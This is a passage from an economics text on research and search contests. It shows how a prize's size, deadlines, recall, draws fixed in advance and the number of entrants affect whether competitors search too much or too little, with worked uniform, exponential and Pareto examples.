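Only the sponsor's payoff counts at α = 0, while at α = 1 the prize cancels out, leaving the original objective. When identical players can draw as often as they like, total search cost equals the prize on average, so the term in brackets is zero and α makes no difference. With a prize of 1 in the uniform example, the sponsor receives a result worth 0.933 and pays 1, a loss of 0.067, which is also society's loss. Because the sponsor bears the full loss from oversearch through the prize, it has an incentive to avoid it.

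That agreement depends on full dissipation. In the earlier example with unequal costs of 0.05 and 0.1 and a prize of 1, the players together spend only 0.5, and the low-cost player keeps the other 0.5 as profit. With uniform values, the best result averages 0.917, so the sponsor loses 0.083 while society gains 0.417. The contest is worth holding if the competitors' profits count for more than one-sixth as much as the sponsor's.

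A sponsor who can charge for entry may recover those profits. Ozdenoren and Erkurt note that the sponsor in Taylor's model takes all the competitors' surplus through entry fees, so maximizing the sponsor's payoff is the same as maximizing total welfare with α = 1.

These weights leave out people outside the contest. If each improvement in quality were worth twice as much to society as to the sponsor, the best threshold for two players in the uniform example would be 0.452 instead of 0.225. The best prize for the sponsor would then lead to undersearch from society's point of view.

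Only benefits that grow with quality are a reason to search longer. Every entry in the refrigerator contest had to be free of ozone-depleting chemicals, so a more efficient winner would not have reduced those chemicals any further. Eliminating them was a reason to hold the contest, but not to search longer for a better design. Cleaner air did justify a longer search, because the more efficient the refrigerator was, the less fuel power stations would burn.

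## The prize that makes competition efficient

The planner's threshold does not depend on the prize, but competitors raise theirs as the prize grows. Only one prize therefore leads them to search as the planner would wish. Competitors accept a share Nc/W of all draws. If b* is the planner's best threshold, the planner would have them accept a share 1 − F(b*). Setting the two shares equal and solving for the prize gives

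W* = Nc / (1 − F(b*))

This is the efficient prize, and it equals the total that N players would spend on search if they all followed the planner's rule. Competitors spend the whole prize, whatever its size, so a sponsor who offers this total gets the right amount of spending.

In the uniform example with two players and a search cost of 0.1, the players spend a total of 0.258 when they follow the planner's rule. The efficient prize is therefore 0.258, about a quarter of the prize of 1 that led both players to hold out for the top 20 percent.

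In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that, for prizes above Nc, competitors oversearch exactly when the prize W exceeds W* and undersearch exactly when it is below W*. Competitors accept a draw with probability Nc/W, and the planner accepts one with probability Nc/W*. If W is larger than W*, competitors accept a smaller share of draws than the planner, so their threshold is higher and they oversearch. If W is smaller than W*, they accept a larger share, so their threshold is lower and they undersearch. At W* the thresholds are equal.

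Competitors who use the planner's threshold find results of the same quality, at the same cost, as the planner's own searchers would. A prize of 0.258 therefore achieves a net gain of 0.484, the most that two players with a common threshold can produce. This prize is also the best one for the sponsor, because the competitors break even.

If benefits to outsiders double the value of each improvement, as in the earlier example, the efficient prize rises to 0.365. A sponsor who ignores the outsiders still offers 0.258.

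Expensive draws are a special case because the planner then has every player keep her first result. With uniform values, two players and a cost of 0.2 per draw, a prize of 0.4 leads both players to enter and draw once, which is the best they can do together. Any larger prize makes them reject results they should keep.

### What a win takes and what it adds

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, explain why rivals may spend too much on research. They model two research units that choose among projects, where projects with higher expected yields cost more and society uses only the better of the two results. Suppose one unit's result is worth 5 and the other's is worth 7. Society would have had 5 without the winner, so she has added only 2. In general, if her result is x₁ and her rival's is x₂,

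max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The last term is her contribution, which is her lead if she wins and nothing if she loses. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the market pays the winner the full value of her result. She therefore receives 7 for adding 2, since society would have had the other 5 from her rival anyway. They prove that both units then choose projects with higher expected yields and costs than is efficient. Like Ozdenoren and Erkurt, they keep the number of competitors fixed when they compare the market with the efficient outcome.

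In a footnote, Dasgupta and Maskin mention the opposite problem, that the winner of a scientific competition may not collect all the value she creates. Their assumption about the winner's pay rules this out, but it can happen with a fixed prize. A player who beats a 5 with a 7 adds 2, so she receives less than she adds if the prize is 1 and more than she adds if it is 3.

A fixed prize therefore overpays a winner whose lead is smaller than the prize and underpays one whose lead is larger. A player deciding whether to draw again doesn't know which will happen, so the prize should be compared with her average lead over all the ways she might win.

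Dasgupta and Maskin also find that rivals choose projects that are too similar and, under a condition on the distribution of results, too risky. They leave open whether the market invests too much in research overall. Players in a search contest all draw independently from the same distribution, so the prize has to correct only how long they search.

### The winning margin

The winning margin is the expected gap in quality between the best result and the second best. It gives a simpler way to tell whether a prize is too large.

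A player whose result is exactly at the common threshold cannot win without drawing again. As before, her next draw wins with probability p/N, where p is the acceptance probability.

A win brings her the prize W. It brings everyone together only her lead over the second-best result, which is the best they would have had without it. The average lead is the winning margin M, so the expected benefits of another draw are

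- for the player: (p/N) × W
- for everyone together: (p/N) × M

In equilibrium, a player's benefit from the draw equals its cost. If the margin is smaller than the prize, the draw is worth less to everyone together than it costs, so competitors search too much. If the margin is larger, they stop too soon.

The algebra starts from the planner's condition. At any quality x, the gap between the best two results extends across x if exactly one of the N results is better than x. With a common threshold b, this has probability N · G_b(x)^(N−1) · (1 − G_b(x)), where G_b(x) is again the share of accepted results worse than x. Adding up over all x gives the expected gap:

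M(b) = N ∫ G_b(x)^(N−1) (1 − G_b(x)) dx, over x from b to K

Because 1 − G_b(x) equals (1 − F(x)) / (1 − F(b)), this is the same as

M(b) = N / (1 − F(b)) × ∫ G_b(x)^(N−1) (1 − F(x)) dx

The integral is the planner's expected improvement from one more draw. At the planner's threshold, b*, it equals c, so the winning margin is M(b*) = Nc/(1 − F(b*)), which is the efficient prize, W*.

At the equilibrium threshold λ, the acceptance probability 1 − F(λ) is Nc/W, so the winning margin M(λ) is W/c times the integral. The margin is therefore smaller than the prize W exactly when the integral is smaller than c. Since the integral falls as the threshold rises, that is the case exactly when λ is above b*. Competitors therefore oversearch exactly when the prize exceeds the winning margin at the threshold they use. This test assumes unlimited draws and a planner who would reject some results. In the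 example with a cost of 0.2, the planner rejects nothing, and the prize of 0.4 is efficient even though it exceeds the winning margin of one third.

This test is a consequence of Ozdenoren and Erkurt's two conditions rather than one of their own results. Their March version does contain the winning margin at b*, though under a different description. It expresses W* in terms of the hazard rate h, the density of results at a given quality divided by the chance of exceeding that quality:

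W* = N ∫ u^(N−1) / h(x*(u)) du, over u from 0 to 1

Here x*(u) is the quality at rank u among the results that the planner would accept. The weights N · u^(N−1) describe how likely the winner is to have each rank, so W* is the average of 1/h at the winner's quality. For example, if values are uniform between 0 and 1, 1/h is 1 − x, the distance to the best possible result. The winner's average lead over the runner-up then equals her average distance from that result.

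Francis Galton needed the same gap in 1902 to decide how to divide money between first and second prizes. His biographer Pearson wrote in *Life of Francis Galton* that he knew of nobody earlier who had treated a population as separate individuals with gaps between them instead of as a smooth curve. Among 100 people whose abilities follow a normal distribution, Pearson put the gap between the top two at ten times the gap between the middle two, though the ratio is actually about fourteen. Because results are further apart at the top than in the middle, even a large field can produce a clear winner.

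Tsirelson (2019), in *Expected difference of order statistics in terms of hazard rate*, proved that if the hazard rate rises with quality, the expected gap between the top two results shrinks as the number of results grows. In a search contest, a higher threshold for keeping a result also shrinks the gap, because it moves the winner to a quality where the hazard rate is higher. With two players and uniform values, the expected gap is 0.333 if they keep everything they draw but 0.067 if they keep only the top 20 percent.

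### The same search under three distributions

When each draw costs 0.1 and the prize is 1, two players each accept only the top 20 percent of results and make five draws on average, whatever the distribution. Whether this much search is efficient depends on how far apart the good results are.

Under the uniform distribution on 0 to 1, no draw exceeds 1. Under the exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x), so about one draw in 22,000 exceeds 10. Under a Pareto distribution with shape 2, starting at 1, the chance is 1/x², so one draw in 100 exceeds 10.

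| Distribution | Threshold | Average best | Average second best | Winning margin | W* | At a prize of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.80 | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.067 | 0.258 | Oversearch |
| Exponential | 1.61 | 3.11 | 2.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Efficient |
| Pareto | 2.24 | 5.96 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 8.89 | Undersearch |

An observer could not tell these contests apart by counting attempts or adding up the players' costs. The observer would have to look at the results to detect oversearch or undersearch.

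In the uniform contest, both players end up between 0.8 and 1, so the winner's lead can't exceed 0.2. A prize of 1 therefore always pays her at least five times what she adds.

With the exponential distribution, the prize is right on average but almost never in a particular contest. The winner's lead is below 1 in 63 percent of contests, so she receives more than she adds, and in the other 37 percent she receives less. The overpayments and underpayments both average 0.37 per contest, so they cancel out.

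The prize of 1 is far too small in the Pareto contest, where the winner's lead averages 2.98. Even there, the lead is smaller than the prize 45 percent of the time, but the other leads are often much larger than 1 and pull the average up. The planner would have each player accept only the top 2.25 percent of results, which would take 44 draws on average instead of five.

The Pareto margin in the table, 2.98, is much smaller than the efficient prize of 8.89. A prize of 2.98 would make both players more selective, and under the Pareto distribution more selective players finish further apart. The margin would then be 5.15, still larger than the prize. The margin and the prize are equal only at 8.89. In the uniform contest, the margin grows as the prize shrinks, and the two are equal at 0.258.

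Ozdenoren and Erkurt's March version describes the exponential distribution as the boundary between distributions that tend to produce oversearch and those that tend to produce undersearch. But a prize of 1 is efficient in their example only because the mean is also 1. If the mean were 2, the average winning margin and the efficient prize would both be 2, and a prize of 1 would lead to undersearch. A uniform distribution doesn't always lead to oversearch either. If results ranged evenly from 0 to 15 and both players kept only results between 12 and 15, as they would in this case, the winner would lead by 1 on average, and a prize of 1 would be efficient.

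The sponsor therefore can't judge a prize from the type of distribution alone. The sponsor also needs to know how much the differences between good results are worth compared with the cost of a draw. The general level of the results doesn't matter, because adding 10 to the value of every entry would change neither the margin between the best and second best nor the efficient prize.

### What a wrong prize costs

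Because competitors spend the whole prize on average, the net value of a contest is the expected best result minus W. In the uniform case, accepted results lie in a range of length Nc/W just below 1, and the best of N falls short of 1 by an average of one part in N + 1 of that length. Therefore

net value = 1 − Nc / ((N + 1)W) − W

For two players with a search cost of 0.1, the corresponding formulas are ln(5W) + 1.5 − W for the exponential distribution and (8/3)√(5W) − W for the Pareto distribution.

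| Distribution | Prize | Average best result | Net value | Loss from the wrong prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.017 |
| Uniform | 0.258 | 0.742 | 0.484 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.367 | 0.117 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.933 | −0.067 | 0.550 |
| Exponential | 0.5 | 2.42 | 1.92 | 0.19 |
| Exponential | 1 | 3.11 | 2.11 | 0 |
| Exponential | 2 | 3.80 | 1.80 | 0.31 |
| Pareto | 1 | 5.96 | 4.96 | 3.93 |
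| Pareto | 8.89 | 17.78 | 8.89 | 0 |
| Pareto | 20 | 26.67 | 6.67 | 2.22 |

A larger prize always improves the average winning entry, so a sponsor who looks only at the winner may not notice that they paid too much. In the uniform contest, raising the prize from 0.258 to 1 improves the best result by 0.191 but costs the sponsor 0.742 more.

The winning margin, M, can be used to calculate how much a slightly larger prize, W, would improve the expected best result. Raising the threshold slightly increases the expected best result by some multiple of the planner's integral, and total search cost by the same multiple of c. Since total search cost equals the prize, an extra dollar of prize improves the expected best result by the integral divided by c, which is M/W dollars. At a prize of 1, the rate of improvement per extra dollar is 7 cents in the uniform contest, $1 in the exponential contest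 and $2.98 in the Pareto contest.

This rate falls steadily as the prize grows, so net value rises to a single peak at W* and then declines. Near the peak, an extra dollar of prize money buys almost a dollar's worth of quality, so small errors in the prize reduce net value only slightly. In the exponential contest, a prize that is 10 percent too large lowers net value by about 0.005.

With larger errors, it is harder to say whether too large or too small a prize does more harm. For the exponential distribution, doubling the prize from 1 to 2 does more harm than halving it, but halving it does twice as much harm as raising it to 1.5. For the Pareto distribution, a prize of 20 is more than twice the efficient prize but still yields a higher net value than a prize of 1. A small prize is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice for a sponsor who suspects that exceptional results are possible.

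Suppose a sponsor thinks the uniform and Pareto distributions are equally likely, while the competitors know which is correct. The single prize that does best on average equals the mean of the two winning margins it would produce. This prize is about 2.25, which gives margins of 0.03 under the uniform distribution and 4.47 under the Pareto. It is almost nine times the efficient prize if the distribution is uniform and a quarter of the efficient prize if it is Pareto.

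### Paying what the winner is worth

If a sponsor offered a prize equal to the expected value of the winning entry, competitors in a search contest would spend that entire value on finding it, and the net gain would be zero. This happens at a prize of about 0.93 for the uniform distribution, 4.6 for the exponential, and 35.6 for the Pareto, each roughly four times too large.

The efficient prize, W, equals the winner's expected lead over the runner-up. The net gain is the expected best result minus W, which is the expected value of the second-best result. In the uniform contest with a prize of 0.258, the winner's entry is worth 0.742 on average and the runner-up's is worth 0.484, which is also the net gain. The sponsor pays for the winner's improvement on the runner-up's entry and keeps the value that the runner-up would have provided anyway.

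The utilities based the refrigerator prize on how much electricity they expected the winning design to save compared with the refrigerators people would otherwise have bought. To judge whether $30 million would lead to too much search, they would have needed to compare the winning design with the next best entry. If Frigidaire's prototype would have saved almost as much electricity as Whirlpool's, most of the expected savings did not depend on which of them won.

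That comparison is only a rough guide, because the two firms could learn from earlier attempts and also expected returns beyond the prize. A small lead would not show that the contest was a mistake, since perhaps neither firm would have built such an efficient refrigerator without the prize. The total savings are therefore relevant to whether to hold the contest, even though the winning margin is the right measure for deciding how hard two competitors should search.

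### Adjusting the prize from past results

A sponsor that repeats a contest can use the test without knowing the distribution or the cost of a draw. It only needs to estimate how much more the best entry was worth to it than the second best in each contest. If that difference has averaged less than the prize, the prize is too large.

The average lead shows which way to change the prize but not by how much. In the Pareto contest, a sponsor who started with a prize of 1 and set each new prize equal to the last average lead would offer 2.98, then 5.15, then 6.76, gradually approaching 8.89. In the uniform contest, the average lead at a prize of 1 is 0.067. If the sponsor made that the next prize, nobody would enter, because it is less than the cost of a single draw. Cutting the prize only to 0.5 would bring the average lead to 0.133, which is still well below the prize, so the sponsor would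 have reason to cut it again. The rule also differs from promising to pay each winner her actual lead, which would give competitors a reason to care how much they win by.

The sponsor would also need to observe many contests. In the exponential contest with the efficient prize of 1, a single result points to oversearch 63 percent of the time, and even an average over 25 contests typically misses the true margin by about 0.2. Averages are much less reliable in the Pareto contest, because a few enormous leads account for much of the total. A sponsor who hasn't seen one of these leads will underestimate the margin and may cut a prize that was already too small.

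## Contests with a deadline or a fixed number of attempts

Most real contests end on a fixed date, whereas the competitors discussed so far could keep drawing until they found something worth submitting. The utilities chose a refrigerator in June 1993, so neither manufacturer could keep improving its prototype indefinitely.

Taylor's research tournament ends after a fixed number of periods, k. A player can pay for one draw in each period, so she can make at most k draws. Taylor allows recall, so a player who runs out of time submits the best result she has found, even if it is below her threshold.

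### The same threshold until the end

In Taylor's tournament, a player uses the same threshold from her first draw to her last, so she doesn't become less choosy as the deadline approaches. Erkurt and Ozdenoren prove this by working backward from the deadline.

Suppose a contestant has one draw left. It costs c and raises her chance of winning only if it beats her best result so far. The better that result is, the less she can expect to gain from another draw. At some quality λ, the expected gain equals the cost, so she should draw if her best result is worse than λ and stop otherwise.

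Now suppose she has two draws left. If her best result is better than λ, she will stop after the next draw whatever it brings, because recall means her best result can't get worse. She is therefore deciding about a single draw, which isn't worth its cost. If her best result is worse than λ, a single draw is worth its cost, and the chance to make another one afterward can only help. Her threshold is therefore again λ, and the same argument applies to any larger number of draws. Nothing she learns while searching changes the threshold, because she cannot see how her rivals are doing.

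### The equilibrium condition

Let a be the quantile of the threshold, so that a draw is acceptable with probability 1 − a. The probability that none of a player's k draws is acceptable is A = a^k.

With unlimited draws, a result exactly at the threshold could never win. With a deadline it wins if every rival has run out of draws, which has probability A^(N−1). A draw above the threshold has a better chance. As its rank rises, the chance that a given rival has something worse climbs evenly from A to 1, and averaging the (N − 1)th power of that chance gives (1 − A^N) / (N(1 − A)). A player at the threshold must be indifferent between stopping and drawing again, so

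c = W(1 − a) × [ (1 − A^N) / (N(1 − A)) − A^(N−1) ]

The term in brackets is the average rise in her chance of winning when an acceptable draw replaces a result at the threshold. The distribution of quality doesn't appear, so the equilibrium is distribution-free here too. As the number of draws grows, A shrinks toward zero and the condition becomes the one for unlimited draws, c = W(1 − a)/N.

With two players, the bracket reduces to (1 − a^k)/2. If each can draw twice and a draw costs a tenth of the prize, the condition is

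(1 − a)² (1 + a) = 0.2

which gives a ≈ 0.652. Each player accepts the top 35 percent of results on her first draw. She needs a second draw 65 percent of the time, so she makes 1.65 draws on average and spends 0.165 of the prize. Together the players spend about a third of the prize and keep the rest as rent.

A longer deadline leaves them less (N = 2, c/W = 0.1, amounts as shares of the prize):

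| Most draws allowed | Accepts the top | Average draws each | Total cost | Rent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 34.8% | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 30.3% | 2.18 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 25.8% | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 21.9% | 4.19 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 20% | 5 | 1.00 | 0 |

A limit of ten draws is twice the average number players would use without a limit, yet it still leaves them 16 percent of the prize. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) calculate a threshold of 12.16 for a ten-draw contest between two players in which quality is exponentially distributed with a mean of 8. This again means accepting about the top 22 percent of draws.

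The rent comes from rivals who run out of draws. Erkurt and Ozdenoren's formula for each player's expected profit is

V = W × [ (1 − A) A^(N−1) + A^N / N ]

The first term is the chance that she finds something acceptable and none of her rivals does. The second is the chance that nobody does, in which case she wins one time in N. Her rent therefore equals the prize money she expects to win in contests where all her rivals run out. Her expected winnings in the other contests exactly cover her search costs. In the two-draw example, a rival runs out 43 percent of the time, and the two terms are 0.244 and 0.090.

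### One more rival

Taylor concluded that each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants grows, and gave this as the reason a sponsor should limit entry. The claim holds when draws are unlimited, but Erkurt and Ozdenoren show in the August version of their paper that it can fail under a deadline.

When another rival joins, a player holding a result at the threshold finds searching less attractive, because more people share the prize and a new acceptable draw is less likely to win. But stopping also becomes less attractive, because her present result can now win only if one more person fails.

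If a third player joins the two-draw contest and everyone keeps the threshold of 0.652, an acceptable draw wins 54 percent of the time instead of 71 percent, and a result at the threshold wins 18 percent of the time instead of 43 percent. The difference between the two chances of winning grows from 0.29 to 0.35, which raises the value of another draw from 0.1 of the prize to 0.123. This is more than the draw costs, so everyone becomes choosier.

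As more players join, the smaller share eventually matters more (k = 2, c/W = 0.1):

| Players | Threshold quantile | Average draws each | Total cost | Rent each | Threshold quantile with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.335 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.163 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0.68 | 0.079 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.84 | 0.031 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
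| 7 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.30 |

The number of draws changes with the threshold, so Taylor's claim fails for effort as well. However, going from two players to four adds only 0.06 draws per player, while the extra players alone double the total cost.

Four players with two draws each are also choosier than four players with unlimited draws. This is because a rival with only two draws often ends up with a poor one, so an acceptable draw is more likely to win than it would be against rivals who keep drawing until they find an acceptable one.

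Erkurt and Ozdenoren prove that, whatever the number of draws allowed, the threshold either rises and then falls as players join, or falls from the start. If a draw costs a fifth of the prize, for example, the two-draw thresholds for two, three and four players are 0.48, 0.47 and 0.25, so Taylor's original claim is correct in that case. But for any given number of players, the threshold keeps rising until that many have joined if the cost of a draw is low enough.

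In the formula for how the threshold changes when another player joins, the effect that raises the threshold is proportional to the players' rent. With unlimited draws there is no rent, so only the discouraging effect remains.

Erkurt and Ozdenoren also cite a June 2026 working paper, *The neglected encouragement effect in small-scale research tournaments*, in which Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor independently make the same correction. Taylor also wrote the 1995 tournament paper.

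### The efficient prize under a deadline

The planner has to respect the deadline as well. Let H(x) be the chance that a rival's final result is worse than x. If the planner counts only search costs, the best threshold b satisfies

∫ H(x)^(N−1) (1 − F(x)) dx = c, over x from b to K

The only change from the unlimited contest is that H allows for rivals who ran out of draws. With uniform values, two players and two draws each, quality and quantile coincide, and the condition becomes

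(1 − a)² (1 + 2a²) / 6 = c

At a search cost of c = 0.1, the best threshold is a = 0.280. Competitors choose this threshold when the prize is 2c / ((1 − a)²(1 + a)), or about 0.301. Without a deadline, the efficient prize was 0.258.

The required prize rises for two reasons. First, a rival may fail to find anything good, so another draw is worth more to the planner, who raises the threshold from 0.225 to 0.280. Inducing that threshold would take a prize of 0.278 even without a deadline. Second, the prize must rise further because a player with a deadline has less reason to draw again, since her present result might win anyway, and then a better one earns her nothing extra.

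The deadline matters much more if quality is exponential with a mean of 1 (two players, c = 0.1; the net values are the best result minus search costs):

| Distribution | Most draws each | Planner's quantile | Efficient prize | Net value at that prize | Net value at a prize of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No limit | 0.225 | 0.258 | 0.484 | −0.067 |
| Uniform | 2 | 0.280 | 0.301 | 0.483 | 0.460 |
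| Exponential | No limit | 0.800 | 1.00 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.888 | 8.47 | 1.69 | 1.66 |

In the uniform case, a deadline of two draws loses almost nothing when the prize is set correctly, because the planner would rarely want a third draw. If the prize is 1, players still hold out for too high a value, 0.652 instead of 0.280, but the deadline stops them after two draws, and the loss caused by the wrong prize falls from 0.550 to 0.024.

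In the exponential case, a prize of 1 is efficient without a deadline but leads to undersearch with one. The planner would have a player draw again unless her first result was in the top 11 percent. But a player right at that threshold already has a 79 percent chance of winning, and a second draw would raise it by only 1.2 percentage points. The prize would have to be about 8.5 to make a second draw worth its cost of 0.1.

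No sensible sponsor would pay 8.47 for an entry worth 2.07 on average, and doing so would increase the net value by only 0.04 compared with a prize of 1. Removing the deadline and keeping the prize at 1 would increase it by 0.45. When exceptional results are possible, lengthening a contest may do far more good than raising its prize.

Comparing the prize with the winning margin can mislead when there is a deadline. At the efficient prize of 8.47, the best result beats the second best by only 1.16 on average. If draws were unlimited, a margin so far below the prize would suggest severe oversearch. With a deadline, however, a player who makes a winning draw may only be replacing a result of her own that would also have won, so the draw brings her less than the full prize on average.

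Even under a deadline, raising or lowering the quality of all results equally does not change the efficient prize. To isolate the effect of the best results, Erkurt and Ozdenoren cap their quality and raise all results equally to restore the old average. This lowers the efficient prize, so the efficient prize can differ between two research fields with the same average result if one offers a better chance of an exceptional result.

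### When the sponsor and society disagree

With unlimited draws, the prize that is best for the sponsor is also best for everyone together, because competitors spend all of it on search. Under a deadline, they keep part of it, so the planner's best prize depends on α, the weight the planner gives to their profits.

In the uniform two-draw contest with the efficient prize of 0.301, the winning entry is worth 0.739 on average and search costs total 0.256. The competitors keep the remaining 0.045 of the prize. A sponsor who doesn't care about the competitors' profits would do better with a prize of 0.221, which raises the sponsor's net gain from 0.438 to 0.473. At that prize, competitors reject only the bottom 9 percent of first draws, instead of the bottom 28 percent. The sponsor's best prize therefore leads to undersearch, even though nobody outside the contest benefits from the results.

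At a prize of 1, society's gain and the sponsor's gain differ much more. Society gains 0.460 from the contest, but the sponsor loses 0.210 because it pays 1 for an entry worth 0.790. The competitors keep 0.670. A deadline therefore protects society from an excessive prize much better than it protects the sponsor, unless the sponsor can recover some of the competitors' gain through an entry fee.

### Draws without recall

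Suppose that a player who draws again must give up her current result, as when a job offer expires, and so has to submit her last draw. Drawing again then risks a worse result in addition to the search cost, so she accepts a lower first draw. With two players, two draws and c/W = 0.1, the threshold quantile for the first draw satisfies a² + a = 0.8 and is 0.525, compared with 0.652 under recall.

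Even if the second draw were free, a player without recall would risk ending up with a worse result by taking it, and so would keep any first draw above quantile 0.618. A player with recall would always take the free draw.

Without recall, players do lower their standards as the deadline approaches. If the same two players could draw three times, they would accept only about the top 37 percent of results on the first draw and the top 43 percent on the second, and would have to accept any result on the third.

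Adding rivals again has two opposing effects. When each player has two draws, the first-draw threshold is 0.525 with two players, 0.594 with three, 0.625 with four, 0.629 with five and 0.590 with six. Erkurt and Ozdenoren prove that in the two-draw case the threshold has at most one peak as the number of players grows, but whether this holds for longer contests without recall is still unknown.

### Draws fixed in advance

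A firm may also have to commit to a research budget before it sees any results, for example because it orders a batch of tests all at once. Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, model such a contest. Each firm chooses its effort z, and the chance that its best result is worse than x is F(x)^z, as if it had made z draws from the distribution F and kept the best. Hudja and colleagues describe this model and a similar one by Baye and Hoppe (2003) as contests without feedback. In Taylor's tournament, by contrast, each player sees her own results as she goes.

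All draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. A firm that makes three of the twelve draws in a contest therefore wins a quarter of the time. In Tullock's best-known model of lobbying, a lobbyist's chance of winning a favor likewise equals her share of total spending. A search contest in which the number of draws is fixed in advance is thus a lottery contest, with each draw a ticket costing c.

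If a firm makes z draws and its rivals make y in total, its expected profit is

W × z / (z + y) − cz

An extra draw raises its expected winnings at the rate W × y / (z + y)², and the firm adds draws until this rate equals c. When all N firms have the same cost, y is (N − 1)z, so each firm spends W(N − 1)/N² and total spending is

W × (N − 1) / N

Two firms therefore spend half of the prize, three spend two-thirds, and ten spend 90 percent. (Fullerton and McAfee also include a fixed cost of taking part, which is left out here.)

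The firms spend less than the whole prize because each competes partly with itself. Suppose an extra draw is the best of all. With two equal firms, there is an even chance that the previous best draw belonged to the same firm, which would have won anyway. Only half of all winning extra draws take the prize from the rival, so firms value an extra draw at half of what it would otherwise be worth. A searcher who has unlimited draws and decides after each one whether to continue never has this problem, since she draws again only when she has nothing that could win.

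In this kind of contest, each firm's effort always falls as rivals join. Each firm spends 25 percent of the prize with one rival, 22 percent with two and 19 percent with three. Firms choose how many draws to make before they see any results, so they are not tempted to rely on a mediocre result, and another rival can only discourage effort.

Fixing the number of draws in advance also changes the outcome when players have unequal costs. Take the earlier case in which one player pays 0.05 per draw, her rival pays 0.1 and the prize is 1. With unlimited draws, the low-cost player won three times out of four and her rival broke even. With draws fixed in advance, the low-cost player makes 4.4 draws and wins two-thirds of the time, and her rival makes 2.2. Their expected profits are 0.44 and 0.11. Fullerton and McAfee show that only the players with the lowest costs take part. With two of them active,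 a third stays out if its cost is at least the sum of theirs, which is 0.15 in this case.

To find the efficient prize, take uniform values and a cost of 0.01. The best of n draws is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the planner maximizes

n/(n + 1) − 0.01n

The best total is nine draws, which produce a result worth 0.90 at a cost of 0.09. Which firm makes them doesn't matter to the planner. Two firms together spend half the prize, so a prize of 0.18 leads them to spend 0.09. Under the formula, each firm makes 4.5 draws. If they can make only whole draws, in one equilibrium one firm makes four and the other makes five. They might also both make four or both make five, but either outcome lowers the net value by only about 0.001.

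Deciding in advance how many draws to make wastes some effort even at the efficient prize, because nobody can stop early after a lucky draw. The nine draws yield a net value of 0.81. Two players who could search one draw at a time without a deadline would yield 0.837, and the sponsor would need a prize of only 0.082 instead of 0.18. Committing to a batch makes more sense when time is short, because the players can make all the draws at once.

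A prize that is too large reduces net value less when firms fix their number of draws in advance. At a prize of 1, the two firms together make 50 draws instead of nine, and the net value falls to 0.48. Players searching one draw at a time would make 100 draws on average and spend an amount equal to the prize on an entry worth slightly less.

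## The number of competitors and the form of the reward

The number of competitors has so far been assumed fixed, like the cost of a draw, but a sponsor can often choose it or leave the contest open to anyone. Fourteen manufacturers wanted to compete for the refrigerator prize, and the utilities let two of them build prototypes.

### Free entry

Competitors who face a deadline keep part of the prize as profit, which attracts others. In Taylor's tournament, as Ozdenoren and Erkurt describe it, firms keep entering until their number reaches W/c, the prize divided by the cost of a draw, and each firm draws only once. With a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.1, ten firms enter. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of their ten draws is worth 0.909 on average. The firms spend 1.0 in total, so the contest loses 0.091 on average.

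At the same prize, two firms with two draws each produced a net gain of 0.460, because their best result was worth 0.790 and they spent 0.33 on search. Free entry improves the best result by 0.12 but adds 0.67 in search costs. The sponsor still benefits, because it pays 1 either way and a better entry cuts its loss from 0.210 to 0.091. A sponsor who can't charge for entry may therefore want more competitors than is best for society.

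With unlimited draws, there is no profit to attract more rivals. Competitors spend 1 in total whether there are two or ten, but the average value of the result they find falls from 0.933 with two competitors to 0.909 with ten.

Free entry does much less harm when the prize is small. If a draw costs 0.01, a prize of 0.09 attracts nine firms that draw once each, for a net gain of 0.81, the most that any number of single draws can achieve.

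### Why two competitors are best without a deadline

The efficient prize depends on the number of competitors, so a fair comparison of field sizes has to reset the prize each time. With uniform values and unlimited draws, the efficient prize is √(Nc/(N + 1)) and the net gain is

net gain = 1 − 2√(Nc/(N + 1))

This falls as N grows (c = 0.01):

| Competitors | Efficient prize | Each accepts the top | Total draws | Average best result | Net gain |
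|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.082 | 24% | 8.2 | 0.918 | 0.837 |
| 3 | 0.087 | 35% | 8.7 | 0.913 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 55% | 9.1 | 0.909 | 0.817 |
| 9 | 0.095 | 95% | 9.5 | 0.905 | 0.810 |

The larger fields make more draws but produce a worse winning find. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that two competitors are best for every continuous distribution, including those in which very large finds are relatively likely.

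The proof compares groups of players that spend the same amount on search. Three players who each accept the top 30 percent of draws make ten draws in total on average, as do two players who each accept the top 20 percent. The pair finds something in the top 10 percent of all possible results 75 percent of the time, and the trio 70 percent. For the top 5 percent, the chances are 43.8 percent for the pair and 42.1 percent for the trio.

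In general, suppose N + 1 players each accept a share p of draws. Replace them with N players who each accept the smaller share pN/(N + 1), which leaves total cost unchanged. Pick any quality that the N players would accept, and let t be the share of their accepted results below it. All N of them fall short of that quality with probability t^N. In the larger field, the share of accepted results below it is (Nt + 1)/(N + 1), so everyone falls short with probability

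((Nt + 1)/(N + 1))^(N+1)

The fraction is the average of N copies of t and a single 1. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so this probability is at least t^N. The smaller field is therefore more likely to reach any given quality, and choosing its best threshold can only improve it.

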